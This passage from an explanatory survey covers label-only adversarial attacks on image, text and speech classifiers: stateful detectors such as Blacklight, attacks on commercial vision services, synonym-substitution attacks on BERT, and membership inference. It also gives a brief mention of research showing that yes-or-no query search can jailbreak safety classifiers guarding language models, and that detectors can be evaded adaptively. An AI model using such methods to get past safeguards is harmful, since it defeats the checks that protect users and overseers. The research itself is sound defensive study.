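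Aithal and Li count a targeted attack as successful if the final image gets the target label, however far it is from the source input. By that measure, an attack that starts from an image with the target label can hardly fail against a network that answers consistently, so HopSkipJump scores 100% against six adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks in their comparison. That score doesn't measure how far adversarial training has moved the boundary, so it can't show that scrambling is the better defence.

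Aithal and Li also tried higher query limits, up to 10^10 per image, and found no significant increase in the attacks' success. At 1,000 queries a second, 10^10 queries would take almost four months, so the attacks must have stopped well before the limit. They didn't test any attacks designed for noisy answers, such as PopSkipJump, so their results show that standard attacks break down when the answers near the boundary are mostly noise, but not how an attack that models the noise would do.

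Chen and colleagues suggest the simpler defence of answering "unknown" whenever the confidence is low. This is better for honest users, who get no answer instead of an arbitrary one. Its effect on attackers depends on their goal. An attacker who needs a particular wrong label has to cross the whole "unknown" zone, so the nearest success is farther away. If the attacker only wants the classifier not to recognise the image, an "unknown" answer is enough, and the defence brings the nearest success closer because the "unknown" zone begins before the original boundary.

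### Linking similar queries

A decision-based attack sends the classifier many versions of nearly the same picture. Honest users rarely do this, so a defender can record past queries and look for new ones that resemble them. Researchers call this a stateful defence because the response to a query depends on earlier queries.

The first such system, Stateful Detection, uses a neural network to turn each query into a short list of numbers, with similar lists for similar images. It raises an alarm when a new query is too close to its nearest neighbours among the stored queries. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Blacklight* that the network is difficult to train, so the system's designers used it only on small images such as those in CIFAR-10. They add that comparing queries takes a lot of computation, which the system limits by clearing its record after each alarm. In their tests it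 flagged less than 2% of the queries in an attack, so an attacker with many accounts could easily continue despite the alarms.

Blacklight replaces the comparison network with fingerprints. With the settings that Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) tested in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, the defender rounds brightness values into bins 50 steps wide, cuts the result into short overlapping strings of 20 or 50 values, and puts each string through a one-way hash function, which gives equal strings equal codes but makes it impractical to recover a string from its code. The fingerprint consists of 50 of these codes. If a new fingerprint shares enough codes with an old one, the two pictures are probably versions of each other. Looking up codes is fast however many queries the store holds, and the store covers all accounts.

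This method easily detects HopSkipJump's probes. When the current image is at an L2 distance of 10 from a 224 by 224 source input, a probe typically changes each value by about 0.00004 of a brightness step. If the values are spread evenly across the bins, about nine probes in ten leave every value in the same bin, so their fingerprints are identical to that of the image at the centre of the batch.

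Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks, including the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump. It detected most of them after two to six queries, and the Boundary Attack after fewer than 40 on average. When the defender rejected every query that Blacklight flagged, no attack succeeded, even if the attacker kept querying after being detected. With Stateful Detection, persistent attackers succeeded between 78% and 100% of the time. Li and colleagues also simulated attackers who learned the exact gradient from each query. Blacklight detected all of the attacks based on Carlini and Wagner's method and 81% of those based on another gradient method, so it doesn't depend on attacks needing many queries.

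Detection has a cost for honest users too, because some of them send similar pictures for innocent reasons. Hooda and colleagues proved that a defender can't freely reduce false alarms without giving up some detection. Their simplest model rounds each value of a query to the nearest whole number and raises an alarm only if the result exactly matches an earlier one. The attacker's noise has standard deviation β in each of d values. If the false-alarm rate is α, the detection rate is at most

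1 − (1 − α) × [1 − (2Φ(0.5/β) − 1)^d],

where Φ is the standard normal probability used earlier. The part in square brackets is the probability that the noise moves at least one value by more than half a unit. (The paper prints (2 − 2Φ(0.5/β))^d there, which is the probability that every value moves that far. The printed limit is still correct, but it is so close to 1 for large d that it rules out almost nothing.)

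For an image with 3,072 values and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the limit is 99.8% when β is 0.1 but only about 8% when β is 0.15. Exact matching therefore fails quite suddenly as the queries spread out, which is why real detectors look for partial matches.

A second theorem covers detectors that allow some difference between queries, but it is much weaker in practice. Even for a perfect measure of similarity, it limits detection only when the attacker's noise is about as large as the average distance between two unrelated images, and attacks use far smaller changes. Hooda and colleagues tested Blacklight and a similar system called PIHA on up to a million images and found that higher detection rates always came with more false alarms. Larger noise made this trade-off worse for the defender but also gave the attacker a less useful estimate of the gradient.

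Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, try to reduce false alarms by tracking how confidence scores change over time. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so each score in an attack tends to depend on the scores before it. Lee and colleagues expect no such pattern in a set of similar pictures that aren't part of an attack.

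Their detector first groups similar queries, using secret random numbers in the comparison. Once a group has at least 15 queries, the detector tracks the classifier's confidence in the first query's label across the group. It then uses the Ljung–Box test, a standard statistical test, to check whether the confidence values are correlated with earlier ones. The defender has access to these values even if users see only labels.

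The researchers compared the detector with Blacklight on four kinds of query sequence, using 100 sequences of each kind, with 50 queries per sequence. The table shows how many sequences of ImageNet images each detector flagged.

| Type of sequence | Blacklight, standard settings | Blacklight, tuned | Two-phase detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 41 | 100 |
| Unrelated images | 18 | 0 | 0 |
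| One image with random noise added | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Successive stills from a camera | 96 | 0 | 0 |

Blacklight's two columns show the trade-off. With its standard settings, Blacklight flagged nearly every sequence of camera stills. After tuning, it raised no false alarms but missed more than half of the attacks. Using the scores as a second source of evidence avoided both problems in this test. In a harder test, the researchers hid 50 attack queries among 7,000 innocent ones. On average, about 6% of the ImageNet queries that the new detector flagged were innocent, compared with 42% for Blacklight with its standard settings.

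Camera stills may sometimes be hard to tell apart from attacks. If a scene changes slowly, for example as it gets dark, the classifier's confidence may drift too, making successive scores correlated even though nobody is attacking. The experiments used only a few video sources, so they can't show how often this would happen.

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues showed in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) that attackers can defeat stateful detectors, including Blacklight, by adapting to them.

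Detectors also have to react quickly. Lee and colleagues' system needed an average of 45 queries to identify an attack on ImageNet. That is early in a HopSkipJump attack, which uses thousands of queries, but with a generous distance limit, the fastest recent attack succeeded against ResNet-50 on more than half of the images within 50 queries. When an attacker builds the whole perturbation on a surrogate model, the target may receive only one query, and the detector then has no others to link it to. Li and colleagues therefore suggest combining Blacklight with adversarial training on examples built from several other models.

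## Attacks on deployed services and on other kinds of input

A researcher attacking a network on their own computer can send it a million images with unrounded pixel values at almost no cost. Someone attacking a commercial service has to upload every image, usually pays for each query, and can't see whether the service resizes or compresses the image first.

### Brand and face recognition in 2017

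Brendel and colleagues tried the Boundary Attack on two models from Clarifai, a company that sells image recognition over the internet. One model recognised more than 500 brands, and the other recognised the faces of more than 10,000 celebrities. The service returned a confidence score with each name, but the attack used only the top name. The researchers chose several photographs with a clearly visible logo or face, shrank them to 100 by 100 pixels (30,000 values), and checked that the model named them correctly. The attack succeeded if the top name changed or the model gave no name.

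For a few images, including ones with the Shell and SAP logos, the perturbations scored about 10^−7, as small as on the ImageNet networks. Most scored between 10^−3 and 10^−2. The scores are squared distances, so these perturbations were roughly 100 to 300 times as long as the smallest ones, and they typically changed each value by 8 to 25 brightness steps. Some of the pictures had slightly noticeable noise, but Brendel and colleagues judged most of the pictures nearly indistinguishable from the originals.

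Clarifai's models may have had more distant boundaries, or the attack may have stopped early. The paper gives no query counts for these runs, so we can't tell which. In the untargeted ImageNet run tabulated earlier, the score passed through the same range between about 1,000 and 2,000 queries.

Rounding in the uploaded image file also limits how small a step can be. After rounding, a score of 10^−7 would mean that about 200 of the 30,000 values had changed by one brightness level each and the rest had not changed.

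*PuriDefense* (2024) describes a similar trial on Google's Vision service with a single photograph. The Boundary Attack removed "dog" from the service's top five labels with an almost imperceptible change. A result from one photograph doesn't establish how often the attack succeeds.

### Commercial labelling services in 2026

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* tested DPAttack on four image-labelling services, using a random sample of ImageNet images. DPAttack begins with a patterned list of signs and then flips groups of them. The paper compared it only with ADBA because queries to the services were expensive. The table shows success rates, with the median number of queries per successful attack in brackets, for the version of DPAttack that chooses a block size for each image.

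| Service | ADBA, L-infinity limit 0.05 | DPAttack, limit 0.05 | ADBA, limit 0.1 | DPAttack, limit 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagga | 83% (61) | 100% (23) | 99% (41) | 100% (16) |
| Google Cloud Vision | 53% (26) | 100% (21) | 68% (24) | 100% (15) |
| Tencent | 33% (25) | 75% (23) | 56% (33) | 97% (17) |
| Baidu | 65% (25) | 90% (21) | 80% (24) | 99% (16) |

The paper uses 200 images per test as its general setting but gives no separate sample size or query limit for the services. All the rates are whole percentages, which would fit 100 images per service, though they may be rounded.

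ADBA's lower rates may partly reflect a tight query limit. Its successful attacks on Google, Tencent and Baidu averaged only 26 to 35 queries. On ResNet-50, its average was 32 with a limit of 50 queries and 128 with a limit of 500.

These results are better evidence that the services are easy to fool than that gradual search works on them. DPAttack uses about 15 queries to compare starting patterns, so a median of 15 to 23 queries leaves few for any later search. This is close to best-of-N sampling from a small set of very good candidates. The distance limits are also generous, allowing every value to change by about 13 or 25 brightness steps. In a labelling service, many tags may fit the same photograph, so a new top tag isn't necessarily wrong.

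The paper's tests on CLIP are more informative about the search, because the query limits ran from 10 to 40,000. The attacker saw only which category the model chose for each ObjectNet photograph. ADBA, which starts from a list of plus signs, succeeded on 7.5% of the photographs within 50 queries and 99.5% within 40,000. Nearly all of that gain must come from the sign flips it kept during the search. At that limit, DPAttack reached 100%, RayS 95.5% and HopSkipJump only 40%. RayS had done slightly better with 30,000 queries (96.5%), so differences of about a point are probably due to chance.

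### Boxes, outlines and speech

An attacker can turn a more complicated output into a yes-or-no answer. The same paper did this for an object detector, which draws boxes around objects, and for Segment Anything, a model that outlines them. An attack on the detector succeeded if its average precision, a measure of how well the boxes match the true objects, fell below 0.2. For Segment Anything, an attack succeeded if the overlap between the predicted and true regions fell below half of their combined area.

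Within 1,000 queries, the best version of DPAttack succeeded on 70.5% of the detection images and 68% of the segmentation images, compared with 39.5% and 43.5% for ADBA. The segmentation images had about 10 million values each. Neither attack could have come close to the minimum distance in so many dimensions with so few queries, but the distance limit was generous enough that they could succeed without doing so.

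A sound recording is also a long list of numbers, so an attacker can change it in small steps and count a change as successful if the transcript contains enough wrong words. Brendel and colleagues named the speech assistants Alexa and Cortana as systems that show an attacker only their decisions, but didn't attack them. If the attacker has to play the recording aloud, background noise may change the answer from one attempt to the next, so the labels are again unreliable.

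### Why text needs a different search

Text can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. An attacker who replaces whole words has nothing to test halfway between "great" and "terrific", so the attacker can't find the boundary by repeatedly halving an interval, or shrink the step when every proposal fails. Researchers also need a different measure of distance, and they usually report the share of words changed along with a similarity score from a model that compares the meanings of sentences.

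In return, there are far fewer possibilities to search. A review with ten replaceable words and ten synonyms for each has 11^10, or about 26 billion, versions, and 35 perfectly informative yes-or-no answers would single out any one of them. On the flat-boundary model, getting within twice the minimum distance on a 224 by 224 image takes about 31,000 answers.

An early label-only attack on text came from *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020). It keeps a population of altered texts and favours replacements that bring them closer in meaning to the original. According to *HQA-Attack* (2024), such attacks typically start by replacing nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with random synonyms until the label is wrong, which usually takes many changes. The attacker then restores original words as long as the label stays wrong,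 and looks for better substitutes for the others.

For example, suppose a classifier adds up a weight for each word in a review and answers "negative" if the total is below zero. It gives +1 each to "great", "clever", "tender" and "lively", and 0 to "film" and "picture", so it labels the review "a great film: clever, tender and lively" as positive. But it has learned poor weights for some less common words, with −1 each for "shrewd", "delicate" and "energetic" and −3 for "terrific".

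The attacker starts with "a terrific picture: shrewd, delicate and energetic", which gets the label "negative", and restores one word at a time. The attacker sees the label but not the total.

| Word restored | Total | Label | Result | Words still changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −6 | Negative | Starting point | 5 |
| film | −6 | Negative | Kept | 4 |
| lively | −4 | Negative | Kept | 3 |
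| tender | −2 | Negative | Kept | 2 |
| clever | 0 | Positive | Undone | 2 |
| great | +2 | Positive | Undone | 2 |

The result is "a terrific film: shrewd, tender and lively", which a person would still read as praise. Finding it took five queries after the first.

The order in which the attacker restores words matters, though. If the attacker restores "great" and then "film", the label stays negative both times. But restoring any of the other three words would now make the label positive, so the attacker is stuck with three changes when two would be enough. Lowd and Meek's spam attack could escape because it also tried replacing two differences with one. Here, the attacker would restore "tender" and "lively" and change "great" back to "terrific".

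### How well the text attacks work

Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *LBA* that earlier attacks waste queries because they settle one word at a time and don't go back to it. Their attack repeatedly picks one of the changed positions at random and tries a random synonym there. Before using a query, it estimates how promising the new text is from its similarity to the original, its fluency, and a record of which positions have helped produce wrong labels. It occasionally accepts a less promising candidate, which can lead it out of a dead end, and it stores the best adversarial text found so far.

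They tested the attack on BERT, a widely used language model, using 500 texts from each of four collections and query limits between 50 and 1,000. The table shows the results at the middle limit for each collection.

| Texts | Average length in words | Query limit | Success rate | Words changed, best earlier label-only attack | Words changed, LBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 20 | 100 | 93.6% | 16.2% | 12.4% |
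| News | 43 | 200 | 86.0% | 18.1% | 13.7% |
| Yelp reviews | 152 | 400 | 99.4% | 13.7% | 7.3% |
| Long film reviews | 215 | 700 | 88.8% | 10.0% | 3.9% |

Each success rate applies to all the label-only attacks in the comparison, because Guo and colleagues gave them the same random start. The later search only makes a successful text more like the original. On the long film reviews, LBA changed about 8 words on average, while the best earlier attack changed about 21.

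Finding a starting point is less dependable for text than for images, where random noise nearly always gets a different label. Replacing words with synonyms at random may never change the label, or may take too many queries to do so. Against GPT-4o, with 200 queries per text, this random start succeeded on only 51% of the Yelp reviews.

A changed label also doesn't prove that the classifier made a mistake, because a synonym can change what a sentence means. Guo and colleagues asked ten volunteers to judge the sentiment of altered film reviews. For LBA's texts, the volunteers' answers matched the original label 90.6% of the time on long reviews but only 70.4% on short ones. The paper doesn't report how well they judged unaltered reviews, but GPT-4o gave the original label to 91.5% of the unaltered short reviews and 66.2% of those LBA had altered with 50 queries. The attack therefore seems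 to have changed or obscured the sentiment of perhaps a quarter of the short reviews.

*PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the original text instead. It looks for a small group of words that keeps the label fixed when the other words change, then replaces words from that group. With 100 queries per text, it succeeded against BERT on 47.5% of short film reviews, compared with 41.3% for the best of seven earlier attacks.

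These rates are much lower than those in the table above, probably because the tests counted only lightly altered texts as successes. In the reviews where PivotAttack succeeded, it changed about 6% of the words, or roughly one in 20. When one replacement is enough, the attacker can try different words and hardly needs to build on earlier successes. Liang and colleagues ran a further test that supports this. Against an older type of network, they replaced the carefully chosen group of words with a random one, and the success rate on short reviews fell only from 50.6% to 46%.

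Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, showed in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that automated search using one yes-or-no answer per query can succeed against safety classifiers deployed to guard language models.

### Using the distance to detect training data

Researchers also use decision-based attacks to measure how far an input lies from the boundary. In label-only membership inference, they do this to find out whether a particular example was in a model's training data. Models often fit their training examples more closely than new ones, so training examples tend to lie farther from the boundary. Researchers run an attack such as HopSkipJump from the example and guess "member" if the resulting distance exceeds a threshold. One way to set the threshold is to train a similar model on known data and compare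 the distances for examples inside and outside its training set.

This use doesn't require a perturbation close to r*. On a flat boundary, HopSkipJump gets to about 1.7 r* on a CIFAR-10 image after 2,500 probes. This factor depends only on the number of values in the image and the number of probes, so it is about the same for every image and hardly changes the order of the distances.

Local minima do more harm because they inflate some of the measured distances and not others, which could hide the effect of training. The investigator may therefore need to repeat the attack and keep the shortest distance. Even an exact distance is only weak evidence of whether the model was trained on a particular example, because a typical, easy photograph may lie far from the boundary either way.

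### Steps, starting points, cost and stability

The clearest difference between attacking a commercial service and attacking a research model is cost. At an assumed price of one dollar per thousand queries, the Boundary Attack's average of 1.2 million queries on ResNet-50 would cost $1,200 per image, while a 20-query attack would cost two cents. A service's owner can also update the model during a long attack, so an image that fooled the earlier version may no longer work.

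| Target | Small steps | Starting success | Cheap queries | Stable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifai's recognisers | Yes, down to the rounding in an image file | Yes | No | Not reported |
| Labelling services, 2026 | Yes, but the attacks barely used them | Yes | No, though about 20 were often enough | Not reported |
| CLIP, detectors and outlining models on the attacker's computer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, normally |
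| Text classifiers | No, at least one whole word | Often, but synonyms may not change the label | Depends on who runs the model | Yes for BERT, less certain for chatbots |
| Speech recognisers | Yes | Yes | Depends on the service | Less so if the attacker plays the sound aloud |
| Membership inference | Yes for images | Yes | Depends on who runs the model | Needed, and repeated runs must also give similar distances |
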